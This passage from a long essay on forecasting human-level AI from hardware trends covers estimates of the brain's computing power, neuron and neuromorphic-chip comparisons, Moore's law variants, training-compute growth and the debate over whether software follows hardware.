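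Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021) reports that this took networks with five to eight layers of units, each layer processing the output of the one before. *In the Spotlight*, from ELSC, the Hebrew University brain research centre where the work was done, gives the size as roughly 600 to 900 units for one neuron. The *Deep Learning* textbook's chart compares units with neurons one for one, so covering that difference would take nine or ten more doublings.

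Carlsmith describes the network in the 2020 draft, which had seven layers of 128 channels. It accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage and identified very accurately the milliseconds in which the cell fired. Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptor, a molecule that makes the effect of one synapse depend on what is happening around it. When the researchers removed the NMDA effects from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

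The larger network's dimensions determine how much computation it needs. In the first layer, each of 128 channels combines 1,278 synaptic inputs over 35 time steps, which takes 5.7 million multiplications and as many additions. The other six layers add 3.4 million of each. That is about 10 million pairs of operations per simulated millisecond, or 2×10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron. Carlsmith multiplies this by 10^11 neurons and gets 2×10^21 FLOP/s for the brain, about two million times the 10^15 he thinks is probably enough.

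This multiplication gives too high a figure, because the network imitates a cortical cell and only about 16 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cortex. Counting only those neurons gives 3×10^20. That is still enormous, but there are better reasons to doubt that a machine would need nearly that much.

The researchers found a network that works, but they expected that a smaller one might work too, and they released their data partly so that others could look for one. They also set a demanding target, which was to match individual spikes and voltages closely. Nobody knows whether the brain's abilities depend on that much precision. Many neuroscientists work with firing rates averaged over some period, and a model that only had to get those rates right could be much simpler.

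Predicting a system can also take more computation than the system can usefully perform. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but cannot do a supercomputer's work. Similarly, a neuron's response to random input could be complicated in ways that contribute nothing to seeing or reasoning, and ELSC leaves the question of which of these capabilities the brain uses to future work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this directly by teaching a living neuron a task that otherwise takes a deep network, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence for a high conversion factor, but Christiano told Carlsmith that he was very sceptical it could be done.

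The network could also be too small, because it imitates a simulation that may leave out something that matters in a living cell. The experiment shows that treating a neuron as a single artificial unit is a large simplification, but it is still unknown whether the simplification is harmless.

### Chips built to imitate neurons

Engineers have built neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate networks of spiking neurons. These chips provide a less arbitrary conversion factor than Son's, because we can count the transistors used to make their neurons.

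IBM's TrueNorth chip (2014) has 5.4 billion transistors and provides 1 million neurons and 256 million synapses, which is 5,400 transistors per neuron, or 21 per synapse. Intel's Loihi 2 (2021) has 2.3 billion transistors and provides up to 1 million neurons and 120 million synapses. The table applies these ratios to a brain with 86 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses.

| Chip | Transistors per neuron | Transistors per synapse | Brain total, by neurons | Brain total, by synapses |
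|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth | 5,400 | 21 | 5×10^14 | 2×10^15 |
| Loihi 2 | 2,300 | 19 | 2×10^14 | 2×10^15 |

The values in the last column would be ten times as large if the brain had 10^15 synapses. NVIDIA's Rubin has 336 billion transistors, which are equivalent to about 62 million neurons (less than a thousandth of a brain) using TrueNorth's conversion factor, or nearly four brains using Son's.

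The two ways of scaling up disagree because the chips have far fewer synapses per neuron than a brain does. TrueNorth has 256, so enough chips to supply 86 billion neurons would have only 2×10^13 synapses, about a fifth of the lowest usual estimate for the brain. Counting by synapses is therefore safer. It is also more consistent, since the two chips' figures differ by more than a factor of two per neuron but only about a tenth per synapse.

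These factors are seriously limited because they are based on the transistors needed to build simple neurons, which the engineers chose so that many would fit on a chip. The factor per neuron would have to rise a great deal if modeling a cortical cell takes several hundred artificial units, but it could fall just as far if a few numbers can represent what a large group of neurons does.

### Operations per second

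Carlsmith interviewed more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain. He gave the most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the signals that cells send one another. A process inside a cell can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals the cell sends out, so a model that reproduces those signals accurately can leave out the rest of what happens inside the cell.

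Most of the estimate comes from one multiplication:

$$\underbrace{10^{14}\text{ to }10^{15}}_{\text{synapses}}\times\underbrace{0.1\text{ to }1}_{\text{spikes per second}}\times\underbrace{1\text{ to }100}_{\text{FLOP per spike}}=10^{13}\text{ to }10^{17}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

Cortical neurons fire infrequently because spikes use a lot of energy. Carlsmith relies on the neuroscientist Peter Lennie's estimate that they fire about 0.16 times a second on average. Lennie calculated that at 1.8 times a second, the spikes would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Kurzweil assumed 200 calculations per second at each connection. Replacing that with 0.1 to 1 lowers his total from 2×10^16 calculations per second to between 10^13 and 10^14, which is no higher than Moravec's.

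The low figure of 1 FLOP per spike is enough if a spike only changes the next cell's voltage by an amount equal to the strength of the synapse, which a computer can model with one addition. The high figure allows for more complicated effects. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP for the way a spike's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and at least 10 more for learning. Carlsmith rounds this up to 100. He makes a separate allowance of about the same size for learning, partly because the usual way of training artificial networks only about doubles the computation needed to run them.

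The simulation must also compute when each neuron fires. Synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one, but the simulation may have to update all neurons thousands of times a second, even those that have received no input. The amount of computation this takes depends on how detailed the neuron model is.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
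| Simple artificial unit, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model: two equations that reproduce many firing patterns | 13,000 | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model: equations for the currents through the cell's membrane | 1.2 million | 10^17 |
| The seven-layer network of Beniaguev and colleagues | 2×10^10 | 2×10^21 |
| The detailed simulation that their network imitates | Perhaps 10^13 | Perhaps 10^24 |

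Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is already more than the brain's abilities require, so he stops at 10^17. He has the impression that a substantial fraction, perhaps a majority, of computational neuroscientists with a view would agree.

He adds nothing for the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that drift between cells, electric fields, and the activity of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Most of these signals are slower, rarer or less precisely targeted than spikes. The brain has about as many glia as neurons, so even if each took as much computation to model as a neuron, the total would at most double.

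Carlsmith's most important assumption is that a synapse requires computation only when a spike reaches it. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, this takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s before any complications are added. Carlsmith argues that a synapse does nothing worth computing between spikes, which seems reasonable for passing on signals but less certain for learning.

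There are also reasons to think the range is too high. Experiments suggest that the activity of several thousand neighbouring neurons can follow about ten underlying variables, perhaps because neurons are unreliable and the brain uses many of them to represent one thing. A digital computer doesn't need that redundancy. The mechanistic method can also be badly wrong when we don't understand the system. For a V100 chip, counting one operation per transistor per cycle gives 2×10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the roughly 10^14 it actually performs. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger than those for higher ones.

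The limit method uses Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit takes at least k_BT ln 2 of energy, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3×10^-21 joules. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, a 2019 paper on linking brains to computers, puts the brain's power at 15 to 25 watts, and at 20 watts the brain can erase at most 7×10^21 bits per second. (Anders Sandberg, a researcher on brain emulation, published a limit of 1.6×10^22, but he used a minimum energy less than half the standard value.) If the brain erases at least one bit for every FLOP's worth of useful work, it does at most 7×10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith does not consider this argument conclusive, but several of the experts he asked were confident in arguments of this kind.

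The communication method compares how quickly brains and computers move information around. AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts of AI, estimated that signals cross connections in the brain 1.8×10^13 to 6.4×10^14 times per second. The handful of computers it examined made about 1.7 billion such crossings per second for every trillion FLOP/s. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform roughly 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s. That assumption is very uncertain, because engineers choose a computer's ratio to suit the programs it will run. Carlsmith mentions the method but did not check it.

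The remaining method is the functional one, which Moravec used on the retina. Carlsmith's personal judgement, based on all four methods, is that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s. His training is in philosophy, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may lean towards low estimates.

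Carlsmith's range runs from 10^13 to 10^17, a factor of 10,000, so its ends are 27 years apart at a two-year doubling time. Going from 10^15 to 10^21 at the same rate would take about forty years.

### The level of detail

A forecaster who wants to copy a brain, and not just match what it can do, faces a much wider choice. Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 what it would take to emulate a brain at different levels of detail. Their figures, as Carlsmith reports them, include:

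- 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of populations of neurons.
- 10^18 for a network of individual spiking neurons.
- 10^25 for a model that includes the metabolome, the small molecules that take part in the cell's chemistry.
- 10^27 for the states of protein complexes.
- 10^43 for the random behaviour of single molecules.

The first and last of these estimates differ by a factor of 10^28, which is about 186 years of progress at one doubling every two years. They all use the same number of neurons and differ only in how much of the biology the forecaster thinks a computer has to reproduce.

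Sandberg and Bostrom polled attendees at a brain emulation workshop, and most seemed to expect that the necessary level of detail lay somewhere between spiking neurons and the metabolome. Moving from one end of that range to the other shifts the predicted date by more than 46 years. Carlsmith warns that such attendees are not a representative sample of neuroscientists. He also notices that the 10^18 figure doesn't fit the method used for the others, which would give 10^19 (10^15 synapses, times 10 FLOP per synapse per step, times 1,000 steps per second).

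The estimates from 10^25 up are best read as the computation needed if we don't know which details of the brain matter. Someone who copied every molecule would not need to understand how the brain works, but would also be computing a great deal that has nothing to do with thinking. Something similar happened when programmers simulated the 6502, a simple processor with a clock speed of about a million cycles per second, transistor by transistor. On a machine with a clock a thousand times as fast, their simulation ran at a thousandth of the original speed, so it took about a million clock cycles to simulate each cycle of the 6502.

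### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec's functional method avoids the question of detail, but his figure of 10^9 instructions per second for the retina covers only edge and motion detection. Neuroscientists have since documented that the retina also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, adjusts to light levels that vary by a factor of about a billion over a day, and suppresses its output when the eye jumps from one point to another. Moravec's programs did none of this, so his figure is incomplete at best.

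More recent models are built to predict the actual spikes that leave the retina. Carlsmith looked at two, one that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained in 2019 on salamander retinal responses and one that Batty and colleagues trained in 2017 on primate retinal responses. He estimates that they need about 10^7 and 10^8 FLOP/s, respectively, for each optic nerve fibre, compared with 1,000 in Moravec's estimate. With a million fibres, the retina would need 10^13 or 10^14 FLOP/s, as much as Moravec allowed for the entire brain.

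These figures are uncertain too. The salamander model takes about 2×10^10 FLOP/s to predict a single cell, but most of that computation is in a first layer that many cells can share. Carlsmith's figure of 10^7 assumes that 2,500 cells share it. A typical experiment has 5 to 15 cells, and with 10 cells, each would need about 200 times as much computation. Predicting every spike is also harder than detecting edges and motion, and possibly harder than anything the retina needs to do for the rest of the brain.

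Then comes the step from the retina to the whole brain. Carlsmith tried five ratios:

| Basis for scaling | Size of the brain relative to the retina |
|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Energy use | 4,000 |
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1,000,000 |

The low end of the volume-based estimates comes from Sarpeshkar, whose measurements of the retina give 0.4 cubic centimetres, many times the volume that Moravec's ratio implies. This correction alone lowers Moravec's estimate for the brain from 10^14 to 4×10^12. Across every combination of model and ratio, the estimates run from 10^12 to 10^20. This range is wider than that of the mechanistic method, even though this method was supposed to avoid the uncertainties of neuroscience.

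Better measurements would narrow this range, but the retina may not be representative of the brain. It does one specialised job, it probably learns less than the rest of the brain, and its signals flow almost entirely in one direction, while the cortex has many loops. Sandberg objected to Moravec's use of volume because the retina and the brain differ in structure, and preferred to count neurons. Moravec replied that vision is so important to survival that the retina has probably evolved to do more computation per unit volume than average brain tissue, which would make his estimate too high if anything. Both points are plausible, and we don't yet have the measurements to decide between them.

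### Memory and bandwidth

Carlsmith assumes that memory and data transfer keep up with the arithmetic, but he says his understanding is that FLOP/s are often not the bottleneck for AI systems or brain models. For example, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic strengths his brain simulation needed, so he had to regenerate its connections at every time step.

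The V100's 10^14 FLOP/s is inside Carlsmith's range, so a single chip might conceivably match a brain in computing speed, but it holds at most 32 gigabytes of memory. At Moravec's one byte per synapse, 10^14 synapses need 100 terabytes, or about 3,000 chips. The number falls to about 1,800 at the 4.7 bits per synapse that one study found, and rises to more than 12,000 at Buttazzo's 4 bytes. At the high end of the synapse count, these chip counts are all ten times larger.

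The hardware must also read synapse strengths from memory fast enough. If each spike that reaches a synapse requires fetching one byte, the brain's 10^13 to 10^15 such events per second require 10 to 1,000 terabytes per second. A V100 reads its memory at about 0.9 terabytes per second, so matching that rate would take between 11 and 1,100 chips. The arithmetic, at one FLOP per event, would occupy only between a tenth of a chip and ten chips. AI companies get around this mismatch by serving many users at once, so that a chip can fetch a number once and use it many times. A machine running a single brain-like system has no other users to share each fetch with. Brains largely avoid the problem because a synapse stores its strength in the same place where it uses it.

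Anyone who counts synapses to estimate FLOP/s should also count them to estimate memory, and by that count a single V100 has thousands of times too little memory. A machine that does what people do might not need to store a number for every synapse, just as it might not need an operation for every spike.

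## The hardware trend and the dates it gives

Once a forecaster has chosen an estimate of the brain's computing power, the predicted date depends on how fast hardware grows towards it. People use "Moore's law" to mean at least four trends: the number of transistors on a chip, clock speed, price-performance, and training compute (the total number of operations used to produce an AI system). In the 1990s the first three all rose quickly together, so it hardly mattered which one a forecaster meant, but they have since grown at different rates.

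In the table below, the transistor rate comes from NVIDIA's main data-centre chips and the clock rate from Intel's fastest desktop processors. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware and models, measured the other two rates.

| Trend | Period | Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 2017–2026 | 2.25 years | 22 years |
| Clock speed | 2004–2024 | 28 years | 280 years |
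| Price-performance | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 17 years |
| Training compute | 2010–2025 | 5.6 months | 5 years |

### Transistors per chip

Moore's law in its original sense is still going, but more slowly than the headline transistor counts imply. In a presentation on NVIDIA's Blackwell design, Tirumala and Wong (2024) list the transistor count and silicon area of four generations of chips, which together give the transistor density.

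| Chip | Year | Transistors | Silicon area | Transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volta (the V100) | 2017 | 21 billion | 815 mm² | 26 million |
| Ampere | 2020 | 54 billion | 826 mm² | 65 million |
| Hopper (the H100) | 2022 | 80 billion | 814 mm² | 98 million |
| Blackwell | 2024 | 208 billion | about 1,600 mm² | 130 million |

Blackwell has 2.6 times as many transistors as Hopper, but a factor of two comes from joining two pieces of silicon, each about as large as the manufacturing equipment can print. Density rose by only a third in those two years. NVIDIA also splits Rubin's 336 billion transistors evenly between two pieces. So from 2017 to 2026, the count per product doubled every 2.25 years, while the count per piece of silicon doubled every three years.

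Which rate is right depends on what we consider a chip. NVIDIA could join four or eight pieces and the count would jump again, but each extra piece costs money and uses power, so adding one is closer to buying a second chip than to making a better one.

### Why clocks stopped getting faster

A chip's clock sets how many times per second its circuits can switch. Intel's 486 processor ran at 25 million cycles per second in 1989, and its fastest Pentium 4 reached 3.8 billion in 2004, doubling about every two years. Twenty years later, Intel's fastest desktop processor peaked at 6.2 billion.

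Clock speeds had risen because of a rule that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM described in 1974. The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly

$$P \propto C V^2 f$$

where C is its capacitance (the charge it has to move for each volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. Suppose engineers make every dimension of the transistor smaller by a factor k. The capacitance falls by k, the engineers can lower the voltage by k, and the transistor can switch k times as fast. Power per transistor therefore falls by k², and since k² times as many transistors now fit in the same area, the chip as a whole uses no more power than before. When the transistor count doubles, k is about 1.4. The new chip can then do 2.8 times as much switching per second without running any hotter.

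Kurzweil was more generous than this, and counted a fourfold gain at each step.

Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s because voltages could not keep falling. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leak grows steeply as engineers lower the voltage at which it switches on. If the voltage stays fixed, the same shrink leaves the power per transistor unchanged, so a chip with twice as many transistors running 1.4 times as fast uses twice the power and soon overheats. Manufacturers therefore stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors to build more processors that work in parallel.

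Parallel chips help only with work that can be split into many pieces. Neural networks split very well because most of their arithmetic is multiplying large tables of numbers, and the brain is also slow and massively parallel. So the end of Dennard scaling hurt these forecasts less than it might have. But Moravec measured computers in instructions per second when a typical processor worked through one stream of instructions, and programs that must run step by step have sped up much less since 2005 than today's chip specifications imply.

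### What counts as a calculation

The other way to get more computation from a fixed amount of power was to use fewer bits for each number. A computer can store a number in 64 bits, or round it to fit in 32, 16, 8 or even 4. Circuits that multiply shorter numbers need far fewer transistors and much less energy, and AI developers found that neural networks still work with the rounded numbers.

NVIDIA publishes the speed of a single Rubin chip in each format. The last column compares it with Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain.

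| Number format | Operations per second | Compared with 10^15 |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 3.3×10^13 | 1/30 |
| 32-bit | 1.3×10^14 | 1/8 |
| 16-bit | 4×10^15 | 4 times |
| 8-bit | 1.75×10^16 | 18 times |
| 4-bit, for training | 3.5×10^16 | 35 times |
| 4-bit, for running a trained model | 5×10^16 | 50 times |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 1,500, or about 21 years of progress at one doubling every two years. The bottom row also slightly overstates the chip's performance, because it is a "sparse" figure, which counts some multiplications by zero that the chip skips.

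The number format also changes the measured growth rate. NVIDIA gives ordinary 64-bit speeds of 34, 40 and 33 trillion operations per second for Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin, which shows no progress in four years, while 4-bit speed rose fivefold from Blackwell to Rubin. (NVIDIA also lists higher 64-bit speeds for matrix multiplication, which it gets by combining several low-precision operations.) Someone extrapolating the 64-bit speeds would conclude that chips will never match the brain, while someone extrapolating the 4-bit speeds would expect another thousandfold gain in about nine years.

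Neither extrapolation is sensible. The 16-bit figures are probably the best compromise, and Carlsmith's 10^14 for the V100 is also a 16-bit speed. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, finds that 16-bit speed per chip has grown 36% a year. Using lower precision may be justified, since the strength of a synapse seems to hold only about five bits. But the gains from lowering precision can't continue for long, because a 4-bit number can be halved only twice before it reaches a single bit.

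This makes "calculations per second" a poor unit for comparing forecasts made decades apart. By an instruction, Moravec meant a step in a general-purpose program, whereas Kurzweil's calculations from 2000 onward are updates to a simulated connection that each take little computation. In this respect, Kurzweil anticipated what chip designers later did.

### Price-performance

Kurzweil had good reasons for preferring price-performance to transistor counts. Price-performance reflects design improvements such as starting an instruction before the previous one has finished and keeping frequently used data close to the processor. It also applies to machines without transistors, so he could plot 49 computers and calculators across the whole twentieth century, beginning with electromechanical machines, and show that growth had started long before Moore's law.

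Recent chips provide another reason to measure performance per dollar. Epoch AI calculates that NVIDIA's GB300, a Blackwell chip, delivers about 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100 but costs 5.5 times as much after inflation, so the gain per dollar is 37-fold. A forecaster who tracked speed per chip would have counted the gain that came from a higher price as technical progress.

Epoch AI's newest estimate divides the combined performance of all major AI chips sold in a quarter by the total spent on them. To account for differences in number format, it measures performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. On this measure, performance per dollar grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66%, which corresponds to a doubling time of 1.4 to 2.3 years. An older Epoch study of graphics chips released from 2006 to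 2021 found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for the models AI researchers typically used and every 2.95 years for the top models of each period.

The yearly gains behind this average were very uneven. Price-performance rose only 6% a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Blackwell replaced Hopper. Three years of data are too few to support a twenty-year forecast, because a trend fitted to the first half gives a doubling time of twelve years and one fitted to the second half gives one year.

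Prices also depend on who is selling. NVIDIA's include a large profit margin, while Epoch values Google's chips at roughly what Google pays its manufacturers. Partly for this reason, Google's TPU v6e gives about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the average chip sold at the end of 2025. More competition could therefore improve price-performance by several years' worth of the trend without any change in the technology. Price-performance figures also usually leave out running costs. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) excludes electricity and cooling. It also measures only 32-bit performance, so it may understate the performance per dollar that AI developers get.

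### Is the growth rate itself growing?

Kurzweil's forecasts depend on the stronger claim that computing improves at an ever faster rate. In his data, the doubling time fell from three years in the early twentieth century to two years by mid-century and one year by the century's end.

He explained this with a small model, which he sets out in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. Let V be price-performance, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N the resources that people devote to computing. He assumes that better knowledge gives proportionally better computers, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to the computing power in use:

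$$V = c_1 W, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 N V$$

Putting the first equation into the second gives

$$\frac{1}{V}\frac{dV}{dt} = c_1 c_2 N$$

The left side is the growth rate of price-performance. If N is constant, so is the growth rate, and price-performance grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If N grows exponentially, the growth rate does too. So in this model the acceleration comes entirely from rising investment.

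In Epoch's data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose from $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, a sixteenfold increase in constant dollars. The growth rate of price-performance did not rise with it. Kurzweil's fitted curve has a doubling time of about 11 months for these years, well below Epoch's interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Over the nine years from the P100 to the GB300, his curve rises about 770-fold, compared with the 37-fold gain that Epoch calculates. Even if we count a 4-bit operation as equal to a 16-bit one, the gain is at most about 150-fold.

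This is an imperfect test of the model. AI chips are only part of spending on computing, and research takes years to reach the market, so some of the boom's effect may still be to come. A single new generation of chips explains the 2025 jump well enough, though the jump might also be the start of that effect. But over the whole period since 2001, the doubling time seems to have got longer, whereas on Kurzweil's curve it has to get shorter. His model probably goes wrong by assuming that each unit of knowledge takes the same effort as the last. If improvements get harder to find, a rising budget may only maintain the old rate of progress.

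Kurzweil's argument about new technologies holds up better. He accepted that any single technology follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then a plateau. He counted five technologies in the history of computing, with integrated circuits as the fifth, and expected a sixth to take over when transistors had shrunk to a few atoms across. His *Scientific American* article *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008) suggests carbon nanotubes, optical computing and cubes with thousands of layers of circuits as candidates.

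Clock speeds stopped rising around 2005 when Dennard scaling ended, more than a decade before Kurzweil expected trouble, but graphics chips and low-precision arithmetic kept price-performance improving. This supports the general idea that engineers find another way to make progress when one stops working. It is not evidence for the particular successors he predicted, because Rubin still does its arithmetic on flat silicon, although manufacturers stack its memory chips in layers. Growth also hasn't returned to its 1990s pace, so the second half of his chart's heading, "Each time one paradigm runs out of steam, another picks up the pace", has been wrong so far.

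The argument could also become impossible to refute. If any source of further growth counts as a new paradigm, the argument predicts only that growth will continue somehow, but estimating a date from hardware trends requires knowing how fast.

### Why training compute grew so much faster

In Epoch AI's list of notable models, the largest training run of 2010 used 5.4×10^16 FLOP. Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, used about 5×10^26. That is an increase of nearly ten billion times in fifteen years, when a two-year doubling would have given a factor of about 180. Epoch gives the average growth as 4.4 times a year. (The regression it publishes alongside gives 4.7, which makes little difference.)

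Most of the growth in training computation does not come from Moore's law. The computation in a training run is the speed of each chip multiplied by the number of chips and by how long they run. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor for the largest models since 2018.

| Factor | Growth per year | Growth over seven years | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 times | 11 times | About a quarter |
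| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 39 times | Two fifths |
| Length of training | 1.53 times | 20 times | A third |

Because the factors multiply, comparing their logarithms gives each one's share of the growth. Together they produce growth of about 3.6 times a year. This is somewhat below the 4.2 times that Epoch measures directly for these models, because many of the models have incomplete records.

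Chip speed grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, which doubles it every two years, the rate of Moore's law. Developers got the rest of the growth in training compute by buying more chips and running them for longer. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* compares a Google system trained on 800 chips in 2016 with Meta's Llama 3.1, which was trained on 16,384 in 2024.

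Both sources of growth have limits that have little to do with transistors. Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months are not worth the wait, and expects runs for the largest language models to reach that length around 2027. If training time then stops growing and nothing else makes up the difference, annual growth would fall from 4.2 times to about 2.7 times.

Buying more chips takes money and electricity. According to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*, the most expensive cluster cost $200 million in June 2022 and over $7 billion in June 2025, 35 times as much. Another 35-fold increase would bring the price to about $245 billion, and one more to over $8 trillion. The power capacity of the largest cluster rose from 13 megawatts in 2019 to 280 in 2025.

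The total supply of AI chips also limits how fast training runs can grow. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A single training run can grow faster than that only by taking an increasing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI also suggests, without much confidence, that hardware limits have already slowed the growth of the largest runs once, after they passed about 10^22 FLOP, because going further required large dedicated clusters.

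The fastest of the four trends, training compute, mainly reflects how much companies were willing to spend. It also measures a total number of operations, while R in these forecasts is usually a speed or a number of parts, so extending the training curve to 10^15 FLOP/s doesn't give a hardware date.

### One chip, one rack, one cluster

NVIDIA's chips passed Son's threshold of one transistor per neuron, or 86 billion transistors, between 2022 and 2024. Hopper fell just short of it in 2022, and Blackwell far exceeded it in 2024.

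A more realistic conversion factor postpones the date by a generation. At the ratios of IBM's TrueNorth chip, matching a brain takes about 4.6×10^14 transistors if we scale by neurons and 2.1×10^15 if we scale by 10^14 synapses. Starting from Rubin's 3.4×10^11 transistors in 2026, a single chip would need 10.4 or 12.6 doublings, which at two years each gives 2047 or 2051. Starting from Blackwell's 2.1×10^11 in 2024 gives 2046 or 2051. With a doubling every three years, the rate for a single piece of silicon, the dates from Rubin become 2057 and 2064.

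But these counts leave out Rubin's memory, which is on separate chips in the same package. Wccftech reports that the memory has another 2.5 trillion transistors, over seven times as many as the processor. Including them seems fairer, since TrueNorth's count includes the on-chip memory that stores its synapses. The single-chip dates then come six years earlier.

NVIDIA doesn't expect customers to use one Rubin at a time, however. It sells them in racks of 72, which SiliconANGLE reports have 220 trillion transistors each, and its engineers write that they treat the whole data centre as "the unit of compute". For a data centre we can take Colossus 1, which xAI opened in Tennessee in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that by February 2025 it had the computing power of 200,000 H100s. If we treat it as that many actual chips, the total is

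$$2\times10^5 \times 8\times10^{10} = 1.6\times10^{16}\ \text{transistors}$$

The table applies the same thresholds to each machine, with a two-year doubling from 2026.

| Machine | Transistors | One per neuron | TrueNorth, by neurons | TrueNorth, by synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Rubin chip, processor only | 3.4×10^11 | Passed | 2047 | 2051 |
| One Rubin chip with its memory | 2.8×10^12 | Passed | 2041 | 2045 |
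| One rack of 72 Rubins | 2.2×10^14 | Passed | 2028 | 2033 |
| 200,000 H100s, processors only | 1.6×10^16 | Passed | Passed | Passed |

The cluster exceeds the highest threshold in the table almost eightfold. It falls slightly short only if the brain has 10^15 synapses, the top of the usual range, and larger data centres have opened since. Even the 16,384 chips that trained Llama 3.1 contained 1.3×10^15 transistors, enough to meet a threshold based on neurons but not one based on synapses.

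Operations per second give the same pattern. At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on AI chips at Epoch's average price bought about 9×10^13 16-bit operations per second. If that doubles every 1.7 years, $1,000 will buy Carlsmith's 10^15 in about 2032 and the 10^17 at the top of his main range in about 2043. These figures leave out the rest of the computer, and a chip such as the GB300 costs far more than $1,000. A single H100 costs around $26,000 and already performs about 10^15 operations per second. Colossus 1 could perform 200,000 times as many, or 2×10^20. Its successor, Colossus 2, is now the largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch projected that it would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, which is about 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives less than a 10% chance that matching the brain requires more than that.

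The amount of hardware assumed changes the predicted date more than most disagreements about the brain do. Using 200,000 chips instead of one gives 17.6 doublings, which moves the date 35 years earlier under Moore's law. If the budget is the $7 billion of hardware in Colossus instead of $1,000, the date moves 39 years earlier at the current rate of price-performance improvement.

The choice of machine affects the growth rate as well as the starting point. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubles every nine months, and the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. With a doubling every seven months, a thousandfold gap closes in under six years, compared with twenty years for a chip whose performance doubles every two years. But the faster rate comes largely from spending, so a forecaster who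 uses it is predicting budgets and power supplies more than technology.

For the best-funded developers, almost every plausible hardware date has already passed. The dates still in the future, such as 2032 for $1,000 or 2051 for one chip, are forecasts of when brain-sized hardware will be cheap or compact. They matter a great deal for how many such machines people could afford to run, but they don't predict when the first one becomes possible, because the hardware for it already exists in Tennessee.

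## Whether the software follows from the hardware

A data centre with more computing power than a human brain does nothing until someone gives it a program. This is the oldest objection to forecasting AI from hardware, and the main forecasters all accepted it. The disagreement is over whether the software will follow soon after the hardware and where it will come from.

### Missing theory and bad programs

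When Moravec began arguing in the 1970s that AI needed far more computing power, most of the field disagreed. John McCarthy, his adviser and one of the founders of AI, wrote in many essays that existing computers were already fast enough for human-level intelligence. McCarthy thought the missing part was theory, and Moravec recalls him joking that the field needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". If McCarthy was right, computers were already powerful enough by the 1970s, and hardware trends could not predict when human-level AI would arrive, because its arrival depended on theoretical breakthroughs whose timing nobody can extrapolate.

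Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, made a more practical objection in his 2000 Edge essay *One Half a Manifesto*. He accepted that computers double in speed every year and a half, and even that a machine a million times faster might do whatever a brain does. But he thought programmers had hardly got better at writing software, and that programs grew to use up whatever hardware was available. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken an hour to index its files for searching, and his new laptop had to run overnight to do the same job, even though it was far faster.

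Part of Lanier's explanation is mathematical. If the work a program does grows with the square of the amount of data, doubling the data quadruples the work, so a machine that is twice as fast still takes twice as long. Different parts of a computer also improve at different rates. In Lanier's laptop, the disk's capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connection to it. He also cited what he called brittleness. A small mistake can stop a whole program, and large programs accumulate old code that programmers must keep compatible with everything they add.

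Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, argued that programs respond slowly because users keep asking them to do more, and suggested that Lanier try doing real work on a fifteen-year-old computer. He also compared speech recognition packages. In 1985, a $5,000 package had a vocabulary of 1,000 words, needed three hours of training and could not recognize continuous speech. By 2001, a $50 package had a vocabulary of 100,000 words, needed five minutes of training and could recognize continuous speech. This is a fair answer to the claim that software never improves, but the newer package also ran on much faster machines, so the comparison doesn't isolate the software.

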